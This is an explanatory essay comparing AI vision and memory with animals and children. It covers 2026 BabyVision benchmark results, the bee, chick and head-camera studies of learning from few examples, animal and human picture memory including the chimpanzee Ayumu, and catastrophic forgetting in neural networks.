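In 2024 and 2025, the journalist Timothy B. Lee documented leading models failing to read clocks with hands or count the items in a picture. In June 2026 he tested Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for an Understanding AI article, *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*. Both could consistently solve many problems that the best models had failed a year earlier, though Google's Gemini models could not. Lee still judged their geometric reasoning to be about as good as a young child's, and thought that going beyond human ability might take a new kind of architecture.

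Roboflow, which sells computer-vision tools, tested Fable 5 on 67 tasks with real-world images, including counting objects and finding defects. Its report, *Claude Fable 5 for Vision* (2026), rejected Anthropic's claim that the model was the new leader in vision.

BabyVision scores were already rising by then. In February, Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 reached 52.3% in the better of two settings, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*. In August the company released Qwen3.8-Max, which scored 82.0%. Its release notes, translated in Tabbit's *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026), give results for several models with and without a code interpreter, a tool that lets a model write and run small programs while it works on a question. The figures for the smaller Qwen3.8-27B come from the model's page by Qwen, Alibaba's AI team.

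| Model | Without code interpreter | With code interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.9% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.5% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 82.0% | 91.3% |

Fable 5's score without tools is consistent with Lee's judgement, since it is lower than the 49.7% of Gemini 3 Pro, which trailed six-year-olds by 20 points in the pilot. If that gap also held for the full test, six-year-olds would score about 70%. Qwen3.8-Max has probably passed them, since it scored above 70% without tools, 12 points behind adults. With a code interpreter, it was within three points of adults.

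### What made the scores rise

Size explains only part of the rise. Qwen3.6-27B scored 28.9% without tools, and its successor Qwen3.8-27B, with the same number of parameters, scored 65.7%. The smaller Qwen3.8 also beat February's Qwen3.5 by at least 13 points with about a fifteenth of the parameters. Going from Qwen3.8-27B to Qwen3.8-Max added another 16 points. That is a useful gain, but it took about 90 times as many parameters, since Alibaba (2026) gives the larger model 2.4 trillion. (It uses 95 billion of them at a time, so the computation per token grows much less.)

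A new architecture doesn't explain the improvement either, because Qwen3.8 keeps the basic design of Qwen3.5. It still receives a picture as lists of numbers and reasons about the picture in words. Chen and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Lee all thought that progress might need a new design, but the Qwen models improved a great deal without one, at least on BabyVision.

That leaves better training as the most likely cause of the gains without tools. The Chinese company Moonshot AI, for example, described in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) how it trained a model on text and images together from the start, then used reinforcement learning on both. Alibaba attributes its models' progress at office work to more practice tasks and more training compute, which may also explain the visual gains. If so, computing power still mattered, but more during training than when the model answers a question.

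Some of the training may have targeted puzzles like these. Chen and colleagues published BabyVision's questions and answers in January, so later models could have learned from them or from close imitations. But results on other tests suggest a broader improvement. VLMsAreBiased shows altered versions of familiar things, such as an animal with an extra leg. Qwen3.8-Max scored 88.3% on it, compared with 36.6% for the earlier Qwen3.7-Plus. On CountQA, a counting test, the score rose from 77.0% to 82.4%. However, on VisFactor, which tests basic visual skills, Qwen3.8-Max scored 60.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.8%, so Qwen3.8-Max's 16-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on BabyVision overstates its advantage in visual ability.

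The code interpreter's effect is easier to isolate, because the model stays the same. It raised Opus 4.8's score by 53 points and Fable 5's by 48. A program can enlarge part of a picture, measure two shapes or trace a line point by point. For a cleanly drawn maze, it can start at the entrance and keep marking open points next to those it has already marked until it reaches the exit. Even at a generous 100 instructions per point, a million-point picture would take:

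1,000,000 points × 100 instructions = 100 million instructions

The PDP-10 of 1976 could have done that in under two minutes. So models thousands of times larger than anything that machine could hold were failing at a task that, with the right program, needs very little computation. This is good evidence for McCarthy's view, although the models now write the missing program themselves.

Whether such a score counts as seeing depends on the purpose of the comparison. A child who traces a maze with a finger is also using a simple aid, but a child who wrote a program to solve the maze would be showing a different skill. The higher scores, obtained with tools, are the right ones for judging what a finished system can do, and some developers now build the tool into the product. Meta, for example, writes in *Meet Muse Spark 1.3* that the model's visual reasoning "runs through a real execution environment".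 The scores without tools are fairer for comparing a network's own vision with a child's, and they differ much more between models. Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.8-Max are 54 points apart without the interpreter and 10 points apart with it.

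## Whether animals and children learn to see from fewer examples

A network can match a child on a test and still have needed far more examples to learn the task. Zador and LeCun both doubt that animals learn from very little data. Zador argues that much of what animals do is innate, and LeCun argues that they take in a great deal through their eyes. Researchers have tested this with honeybees, newborn chicks, and video from children's head-mounted cameras.

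### One picture of each kind

Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy, posted the bee comparison on the forum LessWrong in 2021 under the username guicost. Shor wanted a task that both bee researchers and AI researchers had studied, and chose learning to sort pictures from very few examples. The best evidence about bees came from an experiment that Shaowu Zhang and colleagues at the Australian National University published in 2004.

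Zhang and colleagues trained honeybees to fly through a maze with three chambers. Each bee entered through a hole in the middle of a sample picture. From the second chamber, it could look through a transparent wall at four more pictures, each with a tube at its centre. Only the tube in the picture that matched the sample led to sugar water. The pictures showed star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. During training, the bees saw only one picture of each kind, and the right answer was always an exact copy of the sample.

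After about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees landed first on the right picture 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They did just as well with two new sets of pictures. The researchers then changed the task without retraining the bees. The right answer was now a different picture of the same kind as the sample, such as another star-shaped flower. The bees still chose the right kind about 60% of the time, even from a set of pictures they had never seen. When all four pictures were identical, the bees chose at random, so they weren't following the smell of sugar.

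It is impressive that the bees could sort by kind after practising only on exact copies. But "one picture of each kind" makes their training sound shorter than it was. If each choice took five seconds, which is Shor's guess, and a bee takes in ten views a second, its training included:

80 visits × 5 seconds × 10 views per second = 4,000 views

The hive also had an exit to the outdoors, so the bees could have seen plenty of real flowers and landscapes. Shor doubted that this helped much, since the bees did no better with flowers than with the other pictures.

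### Comparing the bee's computation with a network's

Shor compared the bees with a network that Lee and colleagues described in 2019. The network is given one labelled picture from each of five categories, then sorts new pictures into those categories. It got 72.8% right on 32-by-32-pixel pictures. Choosing among five options is harder than choosing among four, so Shor estimated that the bees' 60% would correspond to about 55% on the network's task.

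Shor estimated the bee's computation with Carlsmith's method of counting signals, using values from the middle of his ranges:

10⁹ synapses × 0.3 signals per second × 10 FLOP per signal = 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s

10⁶ neurons × 10⁴ FLOP/s per neuron = 10¹⁰ FLOP/s

About a third of a honeybee's neurons are in the mushroom bodies, which Shor took to be the main parts for learning and visual processing. A third of the brain's total computation is about 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP over the five seconds of each choice. Shor estimated that the network used 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per picture, by scaling down the known figure for a larger network. The bee therefore seemed to use 1,000 times as much computation as the network for a lower score.

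This comparison favours the network. Shor estimated that the bees saw the pictures at a resolution of only about 20 by 20 points, 40% as many points as the network had. The bees scored only 60% even with exact copies, so poor eyesight probably lowered their score more than poor learning did. A bee's brain also has to detect movement, judge distances and do much else, while Lee and colleagues trained their network for exactly this kind of problem. And a bee may recognise the right picture but fly somewhere else.

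Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised several of these objections in a comment. He made what he called a wild guess that they should reduce the factor from 1,000 to about 20. He applied that guess to a future AI system and the human brain, not to the bees.

The figure for the network is probably too low as well. Shor scaled it by the number of layers and the size of the picture, and acknowledged that a direct count would be more accurate. Lee and colleagues' network has wider layers than the one Shor started from, and keeps the picture at full size for longer. Adding up its multiplications layer by layer gives roughly 10⁹ FLOP, which would cut the factor to about 20 before any of Shah's corrections. With both corrections, the network's advantage would disappear. Carlsmith's method could also be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, so we can't tell from this comparison whether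 bees or networks use less computation.

The difference in how much practice each needed is clearer. According to Shor, the network needed orders of magnitude more practice problems than the bees did before it could handle new ones. Some of the bees' advantage may come from what they inherited or had already seen, and the maze experiment can't separate the two.

### Chicks that have seen one object

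Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University deals with this problem by controlling everything an animal sees from the moment it hatches. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains that chicks suit this method because they can walk on their first day and need no parents. Chicks also imprint: they treat an object they see soon after hatching much like a parent and try to stay near it, so researchers can test what the chicks recognise without training them.

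*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared networks with 35 chicks from one of Wood's earlier experiments. Each chick hatched in darkness and lived alone in a white box with two screens. During its first week, the only object it saw was a virtual shape turning back and forth through 60 degrees.

In the second week, each chick took a 20-minute test every hour. One screen showed its familiar object, either from the usual range of angles or from one of 11 new ones, and the other showed an unfamiliar object. The researchers counted a test as correct if the chick spent more time near the familiar object. The chicks recognised their object across the new angles, even though turning it could change the picture more than swapping it for the other object. Comparing pictures point by point would therefore not have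 been enough.

To give networks the same experience, the researchers built a copy of the box in a video game engine and moved a virtual camera through it at about a chick's height. They collected up to 80,000 pictures for each of four versions of the experiment. The networks started with random connections and learned from these pictures without labels.

Some networks learned by using time as a teacher. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists for successive pictures more alike. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, measured the error to be reduced as:

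error = −log[(e^(s₁/0.5) + e^(s₂/0.5)) ÷ Σ e^(s/0.5)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the similarities between a picture's list and the lists for the next two pictures, which come within 300 milliseconds. The sum in the second half covers every other picture in the same batch. The error is small when pictures close together in time get similar lists and pictures from other moments get different ones. The network thus learns to treat the changing views of a turning object as one thing.

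The researchers measured the networks' recognition before and after training, with guessing at 50%:

| Convolutional network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from time | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, learning from altered copies of each picture | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, learning from altered copies of each picture | 76.1% | 80.3% |

Many of the trained networks matched or beat the chicks. The networks that learned from time also tended to do well or badly at the same angles as the chicks. Training on the same number of pictures from head-camera video of adults' everyday lives gave similar scores to training on the bare white box. A single object therefore provided enough experience for this task, though telling two objects apart is much easier than sorting photographs into 1,000 categories.

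Unlike the chicks, the networks had some help from labels. To get an answer from a trained network, the researchers added a simple classifier and trained it on labelled pictures of both objects, usually from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles. The networks still did well above chance when the classifier was trained on pictures from only one range.

In a stricter test without labels, the researchers trained an add-on to redraw the familiar object, then checked whether it made larger errors on the unfamiliar one. It did with the convolutional network and three of four transformers. This is the fairest version of the test, but it measured average drawing errors, so the result can't be compared directly with the chicks' choices.

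### What a chick has to inherit

Wood originally concluded from the chicks' behaviour that newborn brains have a built-in ability to recognise objects from any angle. Pandey and colleagues, who include Wood, now argue that the innate part is a general ability to learn from how views change over time, and that this is enough for a chick to learn the rest.

The networks show that this explanation is possible, but not that chicks learn this way. The table also contains evidence for the opposite view. An untrained 34-layer network scored 76.1%, almost as much as the trained 4-layer network. The larger network had never seen the object, and its score came from its convolutional layout and a classifier with labels. Chicks could likewise have evolved a layout that accounts for most of their ability to recognize objects.

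Transformers are a better test of how little built-in structure is enough, because they aren't built to treat neighbouring points in a picture as related. In the 2023 experiments, transformers of most sizes did as well as the chicks or better, and larger ones needed no more pictures than smaller ones. A convolutional network with the same time-based training scored 7.3 percentage points higher. Built-in structure therefore helped, but learning could replace most of it.

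Other experiments with chicks suggest that the answer varies between abilities. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects*, researchers raised each chick with one virtual object, shown either with surfaces or as a line drawing. Only the chicks whose object had surfaces learned to recognise it. Chicks also recognise objects poorly if the ones they grew up with moved too fast or too jerkily. Both results are to be expected if recognition depends on learning from ordinary, smoothly changing views.

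Object permanence, the expectation that a hidden object still exists, looks more innate. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) found that chicks keep this expectation even when their experience contradicts it. A system that adapted to whatever it saw should have lost the expectation.

Even a chick that hatches in darkness may already have had some visual training. Waves of spontaneous activity pass across its retina before it hatches, and Pandey and colleagues suggest that these could organise the visual system into something like a convolutional network.

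### A million years of video, or two

Emin Orhan of New York University trained networks on video from a child's point of view to estimate how much human-like experience a network would need to recognise objects as well as an adult.

Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, combined 1,301 hours of long, continuous video. About 500 hours came from cameras on the heads of three young children, and about half the total came from films. Orhan trained networks on this video without labels, using one of two methods. The first cut the video into episodes of about five minutes and trained a network to tell which episode a frame came from. The second, DINO, trained a network to give similar descriptions of differently altered copies of the same frame.

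The networks then practised on 13 labelled pictures from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the same number that was available to the people in the original human test. With all the video, they had the right category among their top five guesses about 43% of the time. Orhan set the human level at 90% and extended the trend in a straight line, with accuracy on one axis and the logarithm of hours on the other:

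| Labelled pictures for practice | Episode method | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| 13 per category | 900,000 years | 1.4 billion years |
| About 26 per category | 6,400 years | 2.3 million years |
| The whole ImageNet training set, adjusting only a final layer | 3.9 years | 1,000 years |

The estimates are enormous because each tenfold increase in video added only a few percentage points. For the episode method with 13 labels, the gain works out at about seven points, so getting from 43% to 90% would take almost seven tenfold increases. If each had added ten points, the estimate would have been about 8,000 years. Small errors in this gain therefore change the estimate greatly, and Orhan's longest training set was only 54 days.

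Doubling the number of labelled pictures reduced the estimates by a factor of about 140 for one method and 600 for the other. The people in the human test had been hearing the names of dogs, chairs and cars since childhood, so they had labelled examples beyond the 13 pictures. Nobody knows how many more to count, and the answer could change the estimate by thousands or millions of years.

Two years later, Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, got a very different answer. The first study had increased only the amount of video. The second used up to 4,971 hours and also varied the size of the network and the sharpness of the picture. Orhan trained 78 networks and fitted their scores with:

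accuracy = (a₁ log n + b₁) × (a₂ log d + b₂) × (a₃ log r + b₃)

Here n is the amount of video, d is the number of parameters and r is the number of points in each picture. Because the three parts are multiplied, more video helps a large network using sharp pictures more than it helps a small network using blurry ones.

| | Video | Parameters | Picture size | Score with 13 labels per category | Score with about 26 |
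|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest network trained | 0.6 years | 0.6 billion | 476 × 476 | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Projection | 2.3 years | 2.5 billion | 952 × 952 | 83.5% | 93.6% |

The projection passes 90% with 2.3 years of continuous video, or about 20,000 hours. At LeCun's figure of 16,000 waking hours in four years, a child has had that much experience by about age five. But the projection reaches the human level only with the larger number of labels. Matching people on the distorted pictures and sketches of Geirhos and colleagues would take a network of 16 billion parameters and about 14 years of continuous video, which someone awake for 16 hours a day would need about 21 years to see.

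The two studies don't contradict each other. When Orhan kept the network small and the pictures coarse in the 2023 study, the estimate went back up to between 1 million and 100 million years. So the number of examples a machine needs depends on the size of the network and the detail in the pictures, as well as on the learning method. The projected network would have four times as many parameters as the largest one Orhan trained, and it would be trained on four times as much video, with four times as many points in each picture. Training it would therefore take roughly 64 times as much computation. If the projection is right, computing power can make up for a shortage of examples, and part of what looks like poor sample efficiency comes from using networks that are too small.

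### Sixty-one hours of one child's life

Children also learn the names of things, usually without anyone labelling thousands of pictures for them. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this a network could learn from one child's recordings. The child wore a head camera from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of video, about 1% of the child's waking hours, with 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

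The network has one part for pictures and another for words, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training made the lists for a frame and the words spoken at that moment more similar, and the lists for mismatched frames and words less similar. If adults often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the network gradually links the word to balls, even though adults also say it at other times.

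The researchers tested the network by giving it a word and four pictures to choose from. One test used 22 kinds of thing in frames from the child's own video. The other used 64 kinds, each photographed alone on a white background. Guessing would score 25% on both.

| Network | Frames from the child's video | New objects on white |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the 61 hours | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same, with the utterances shuffled | 26.7% | 25.6% |
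| Same, with an untrained picture network | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million pictures and captions | 66.7% | 99.4% |

On familiar scenes, the network came within about five points of CLIP, which had learned from several orders of magnitude more data. Brenden Lake, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that today's models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalise. On new objects (the second column), however, the network scored less than ten points above chance, while CLIP made hardly any mistakes. After training on the 61 hours, the network could recognise this child's ball and car but mostly not other people's.

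Some of the network's errors reflect how little evidence it had. For example, the adults mostly talked about hands while the child was playing with sand, so the network linked "hand" to sand. Vong and colleagues also estimated that one directly labelled picture was worth at least seven examples from ordinary speech.

Children understand about 300 words on average by the age of two, but that doesn't prove they learn from fewer examples, because the child had lived through about 100 times as much experience as the network received. The researchers compared the network with other networks and did not give the child the same tests. The child's choices also helped the network, since a child interested in a toy turns towards it and holds it up. But the network received only still frames and could not act on anything.

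Later projects have collected more video, but it still covers only a small part of any childhood. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) used automatic transcription to include all three children from the same collection, giving it about seven times as much training data. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) still describes the robustness and generality of this kind of learning as an open question. It uses BabyView, a newer collection with 863 hours from 31 children, an average of about 28 hours per child.

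The recordings are also messy, and cleaning them up can give a network help that children don't have. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) started with 478 hours of video and kept 138 for training. It used another network to score how well each clip matched the words spoken and dropped the low-scoring pairs, whereas a child has to work out alone which remarks are about what is in view.

Networks usually train on recordings many times in random order, while a child lives through each day once. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) is about learning from the stream as it arrives. Earlier work had found this difficult mainly because successive frames are nearly identical and the kind of scene keeps changing. Shuffling the frames avoids both problems, so the head-camera results may make learning from a child's experience look easier than it is.

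### What counts as one example

Whether animals learn from fewer examples depends on what counts as an example. The chick experiments show this most clearly, because the researchers knew what the chicks and the networks could see. If a new object counts as one example, a chick needs one, and so does a network in a copy of its box. Counting views gives a different result. Pandey and colleagues assume that an animal's visual system learns from about ten pictures a second, and that a newborn sleeps half the time:

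10 pictures × 43,200 waking seconds ≈ 430,000 pictures in the first day

That makes about 3 million views in the first week. The networks had at most 80,000, about as many as a chick sees in four hours, but training went through them 100 times, so the networks processed up to 8 million. The networks were therefore more efficient than the chick if we count only different views, but less efficient if we count every view processed.

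| What counts | Animal or person | Machine | Which needs less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice before sorting new pictures | About 80 visits per bee | Orders of magnitude more problems | Bee |
| Objects seen | 1 for a chick | 1 | Equal |
| Different views | About 3 million in a chick's first week | 80,000 | Network |
| Views processed, including repeats | About 3 million | 8 million | Chick |
| Experience before an ImageNet test | Roughly 100,000 waking hours by age 20 | 20,000 hours, in Orhan's projection | Network, if the projection holds |

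The table leaves out evolution. If evolution counts as training, as Zador suggested, the machine learned from fewer examples in every row. But the number of ancestors measures how long evolution ran, not how much each animal inherits.

Convolutional networks also inherit a little of what evolution produced, because engineers modelled them on what biologists had found in animals' visual systems. In addition, they start with learning rules and settings that people found through many earlier training runs. A count of examples that includes a chick's ancestors should include those runs as well, though nobody has added them up.

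Which examples to count depends on the question. Someone who wants a robot to learn a new job from a few demonstrations needs to know how much practice it takes after all the preparation. By that measure, the bees did far better than the network. The chick experiments are better evidence on whether animals have a special way of learning to see, because the chicks and the networks had the same surroundings, a bare box. Ordinary networks also learned the chicks' simple skill there.

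## Memory in animals, people and machines

Wood's chicks kept recognising their object through a week of hourly tests. A computer should find this sort of thing easy, since a disk can return a file after ten years without one wrong bit. Yet memory has long been on the list of things that computers do worse than animals. The oddity comes from using one word for several abilities:

- exact storage, which means returning data unchanged to anyone who knows where it is
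- recognition, which means knowing that something has appeared before even though it now looks different
- short-term holding, which means keeping a few items in mind for some seconds while using them
- lasting learning, which means changing for good after one event or a few, without losing what was there before

Exact storage gives a computer only a narrow kind of recognition. Suppose a program calculates an eight-byte fingerprint from the points of every picture it receives. Ten thousand fingerprints take up 80 kilobytes, about 7% of the memory of a PDP-10, and the program would almost never mistake a new picture for an old one. But if one picture shows a cup and somebody photographs that cup again from one step to the left, the second picture has a completely different fingerprint and the program treats the cup as new.

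### Thousands of pictures

People are very good at recognising pictures they have seen once. Standing (1973), in *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, showed five students 10,000 photographs over five days, for five seconds each. The students then looked at 160 pairs, each with one old picture and one new one, and chose the one that looked more familiar. They made 27.2 mistakes on average, so they were right 83% of the time. Some of those right answers were luck. Every wrong guess implies about one lucky guess, which gives:

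10,000 × (160 − 2 × 27.2) ÷ 160 = 6,600 pictures remembered

Standing found no upper limit on how many pictures people could remember. Each doubling of the number of pictures shown multiplied the number remembered by about 1.9. For especially striking pictures, such as a dog with a pipe in its mouth, the trend implied that people would remember 731,400 out of a million. This is a bold extrapolation from sets of at most 1,000. Showing a million pictures at the experiment's pace would take more than two months without a break.

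The test was also fairly easy, because the new picture in each pair was usually nothing like the old one. Someone who remembered only "a wedding" could pick the wedding over a beach. Brady, Konkle and colleagues made the choice harder in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* (2008). Fourteen people looked at pictures of 2,500 objects for three seconds each, over five and a half hours. They picked the picture they had seen 92.5% of the time when the other one showed a new kind of object. They were still right 87.6% of the time when it showed another object of the same kind, and 87.2% when it showed the same object in a different state or pose. Nobody had told them which objects or details would matter. It probably helped that all 2,500 objects were of different kinds.

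Brady and colleagues estimated that a system would need a code of at least 17.8 bits per object to do this well. For the whole set, that makes:

2,500 objects × 17.8 bits = 44,500 bits, or about 5.6 kilobytes

A PDP-10 could hold 200 times as much. But the codes work like addresses, and Brady and colleagues stress that such codes do not measure how much visual information people keep. Nobody can calculate that without knowing how the brain encodes a picture. Even so, early computers did not fail at this for lack of storage.

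Animals cannot say which picture looks familiar, so researchers attach an action to each one. Cook, Levison and colleagues (2005), in *Capacity and limits of associative memory in pigeons*, tested two pigeons over 700 sessions with a growing pool of pictures. The birds ended up at 73% correct on more than 1,800 pictures and 76% on more than 1,600. Correcting for guesses as before gives nearly the same number for both:

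1,800 × (2 × 0.73 − 1) ≈ 830

1,600 × (2 × 0.76 − 1) ≈ 830

Fagot and Cook (2006), in *Evidence for large long-term memory capacities in baboons and pigeons*, tested how many pictures the two species could memorise. According to Tufts Journal's *Smart birds*, the researchers randomly assigned "left" or "right" to each photograph as the correct answer, so no general rule could help. Pigeons answered by pecking the screen and baboons by moving a joystick. Over three to five years, the pigeons memorised 800 to 1,200 pictures and the baboons at least 3,500 to 5,000. The baboons had not reached a limit, and the researchers thought they might have memorised 14,000.

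| | Viewing | Test | Pictures remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeons | Repeated over years | Left or right for each picture | 800 to 1,200 |
| Baboons | Repeated over years | Left or right for each picture | At least 3,500 to 5,000 |
| People (Standing) | Once, for 5 seconds | Old picture against a random new one | About 6,600 of 10,000 |
| People (Brady and colleagues) | Once, for 3 seconds | Old picture against the same object in another state | About 1,860 of 2,500 |

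These numbers aren't directly comparable. Recognizing a picture as familiar is easier than recalling an arbitrary response to it, so the animals had the harder test, though they also had years of practice. But *First trial rewards promote 1-trial learning and prolonged memory* (Cook and Fagot, 2009) reports that pigeons and baboons learned hundreds of these pairings from a single trial each, and were more likely to do so when the first trial was rewarded.

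### Birds that hide their food

Clark's nutcracker, a mountain relative of the crow, lives through winter and spring on seeds it has buried. Miller and Kurtz (2013) say in *Clark's Nutcracker*, a regional radio piece, that the birds can recall about 2,000 hiding places for eight or nine months.

Laboratory results are impressive but more modest. Susan Milius describes in Science News how the biologist Russell Balda built a 30-by-50-foot floor with 330 holes, each holding either a cup of sand or a plug, so that the researchers could decide where a bird could bury seeds. The birds still recovered between half and nearly all of their seeds, more than they would have found by digging at random. In *Long-term spatial memory in four seed-caching corvid species* (1997), birds went back to their seeds after 10, 60, 150 or 250 days. Nutcrackers were very accurate at 10 and 60 days but not after that.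 Two kinds of jay that depend less on buried seeds were only modestly accurate throughout.

Nutcrackers remember places better than pigeons do, but they remember fewer pictures. In the left-or-right task used with pigeons, nutcrackers memorised a little over 500 pictures. Their skill with places therefore does not come from a large memory for everything.

Balda also had a graduate student bury seeds and look for them 30 days later. The student found about half as many caches as a bird usually did. This is only an anecdote, since it compares one beginner with birds that rely on buried seeds for food.

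### Ayumu and the students

A much more famous contest between people and an animal had the same fault. For *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Inoue and Matsuzawa worked with three chimpanzee mothers and their young at Kyoto University. One mother, Ai, already knew numerals. The others learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen, wherever they appeared. In a harder version, white squares covered the remaining numerals as soon as the animal touched the first, so it had to remember where each one had been. Ai's son Ayumu, then about five, did best.

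The researchers then showed five numerals for a fixed time before covering them all. The shortest time, 210 milliseconds, is barely long enough for one eye movement. Random guessing would get the order right once in 120 attempts. Nine university students played the same game. According to Science News' *Chimp Champ*, the students and Ayumu both got about 80% of the sequences right when the numerals were shown for 650 milliseconds. At 210 milliseconds, the students fell to about 40%, while Ayumu stayed near 80%. Ai scored below the students' average and, like them, got worse as the time got shorter.

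Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have an extraordinary working memory for numerals, better than that of human adults. They compared it to eidetic imagery, the ability of some children to keep seeing a detailed picture after it is taken away.

But each student had played 50 rounds, and Ayumu had played 500, on top of his earlier training with covered numerals. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) gave two people practice, and their accuracy rose to match Ayumu's 79%. Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two university students, who clearly beat him. In *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) put the scores at 90% for the trained students and 80% for Ayumu. Cook and Wilson also covered the numerals with a pattern instead of plain white squares, because a faint after-image might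 survive a white square. The students then scored 77% and 81.5%, still about Ayumu's level.

Four people is a tiny sample, but enough to refute the claim that human adults can't do this. In Ayumu's favor, he showed no decline at short times from his first timed session, so the 500 timed rounds can't be the whole explanation. The months of training before them still could be.

The harder versions of the game are better evidence that chimpanzees outperform people. Ayumu reportedly managed 80% with eight numerals at 210 milliseconds, where guessing would succeed once in 40,320 attempts. Roberts and Quillinan, in *The Chimp Challenge*, put the game online and recorded about 16,500 rounds by some 170 people. With nine numerals, players succeeded in only 75 of 2,347 attempts, or 3%, and the best player succeeded in 18%. Roberts and Quillinan concluded that chimpanzees are still ahead. They also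 found 66 players who scored close to Ayumu on five numerals, but this is weaker evidence for the human side than it seems, because they had picked those players for their high scores and the numerals were always 1 to 5, which lets a player work out some of them by elimination.

The typical player completed 24 rounds. For each extra 1,000 rounds of experience, players got about 11 percentage points more of the numerals right per round, though this may be partly because good players keep playing. Nobody in these studies trained people on eight numerals for as long as Ayumu had trained, so his lead on eight numerals could come from greater ability or from more practice.

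### What practice changes

The students' scores rose from 40% to 90% with training, without any increase in brain size. They probably learned to use their attention differently. In the online game, the distance between successive numerals predicted scores better than the viewing time did, which suggests that players were trying to look at each numeral in turn. 210 milliseconds is too short for that, so a player has to take in the whole screen at once.

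Practice can also change how people encode information. One student raised the number of digits he could repeat after a single hearing from 7 to about 80 with some 250 hours of practice, largely by turning groups of digits into running times. When the researchers switched to letters, he could repeat only about six, because his short-term memory still held as few items as before and he had only learned to pack more digits into each one.

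So a low score on a memory test may reflect poor attention or the wrong encoding as well as a small capacity. Read and colleagues argue that chimpanzees hold only about two items in working memory, against about seven for people. Their best evidence is a game of matching hidden pictures, in which chimpanzees did slightly better than chance with two or three pairs and no better than chance with four. They also rely on the fact that about a quarter of chimpanzees in some groups never learn to crack nuts with a stone and an anvil, but this failure could have many causes.

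The difference between species seems larger when the test includes a delay. *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* reviews experiments in which an animal sees one item, waits, and then has to choose it over another. With no delay, trained birds and mammals are nearly perfect. Their scores drop quickly after even a short wait, whereas people can make no errors after 48 hours. Pigeons can remember 800 pictures for years, which is slightly at odds with these results, but the task was different. They learned a fixed response to each picture, while in the delay experiments the right answer changes from one round to the next.

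### Why networks overwrite old lessons

Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, whereas a student who practises Ayumu's game does not forget how to read. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network to add 1 to other numbers, then trained it only on adding 2, and it soon could no longer do the earlier sums.

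A network with two weights illustrates the cause. Suppose it scores a fruit's sweetness by adding one weight if the fruit is red and another if it is round. An apple, which is red and round, should score 1, and a chilli, which is red but not round, should score 0. Training corrects each error by splitting the correction equally among the weights that contributed to it.

| Stage | Weight for "red" | Weight for "round" | Apple (should be 1) | Chilli (should be 0) |
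|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on the apple | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After further training on the chilli alone | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After alternating between the two many times | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The chilli lesson damages the apple lesson because both use the weight for "red", and the chilli's error doesn't measure how well the network still recognises apples. The last row shows that the network had room for both lessons.

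The remedy in the last row, replay, is also the oldest. Developers mix old examples with the new ones. Brains may do something similar. According to one influential theory, the hippocampus stores single events quickly and replays them, often during sleep, so that the cortex can learn from them slowly without losing what it has already learned.

Another remedy is to protect the weights that mattered for the old task. Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind researchers published in 2017, adds a penalty to the error:

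total error = error on the new task + λ × Σ importance × (new weight − old weight)²

Here λ sets how strongly the old task counts, and the sum covers all the weights. In the fruit example, with λ and both importances set to 1, the weight for "red" moves from 0.5 to 0.25 and the weight for "round" does not change. The apple then scores 0.75 and the chilli 0.25, so both answers are somewhat wrong. A perfect solution exists, but it is further from the old weights, and the penalty keeps the network near them.

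Developers can also freeze the old weights and add new ones for each new task. This prevents forgetting entirely, but the network grows with each task and needs a way to select which set of weights to use.

### How current models remember

Large language models mostly avoid the problem by not learning after release. Their weights hold what they learned in training, and any later information has to reach them another way.

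The simplest way for a language model to remember something new is to keep the text in its context window. The model can consult every token there, so it can use a new name or rule after one mention. This is fast learning from a single event, but it lasts only while the text stays in the window. To make it last longer, a program can let the model write notes to a file and put them back in the window next time. Notes are short, so the model has to guess what will matter later. The people in Brady and colleagues' experiment also didn't know which details would matter, but they still remembered enough of them.

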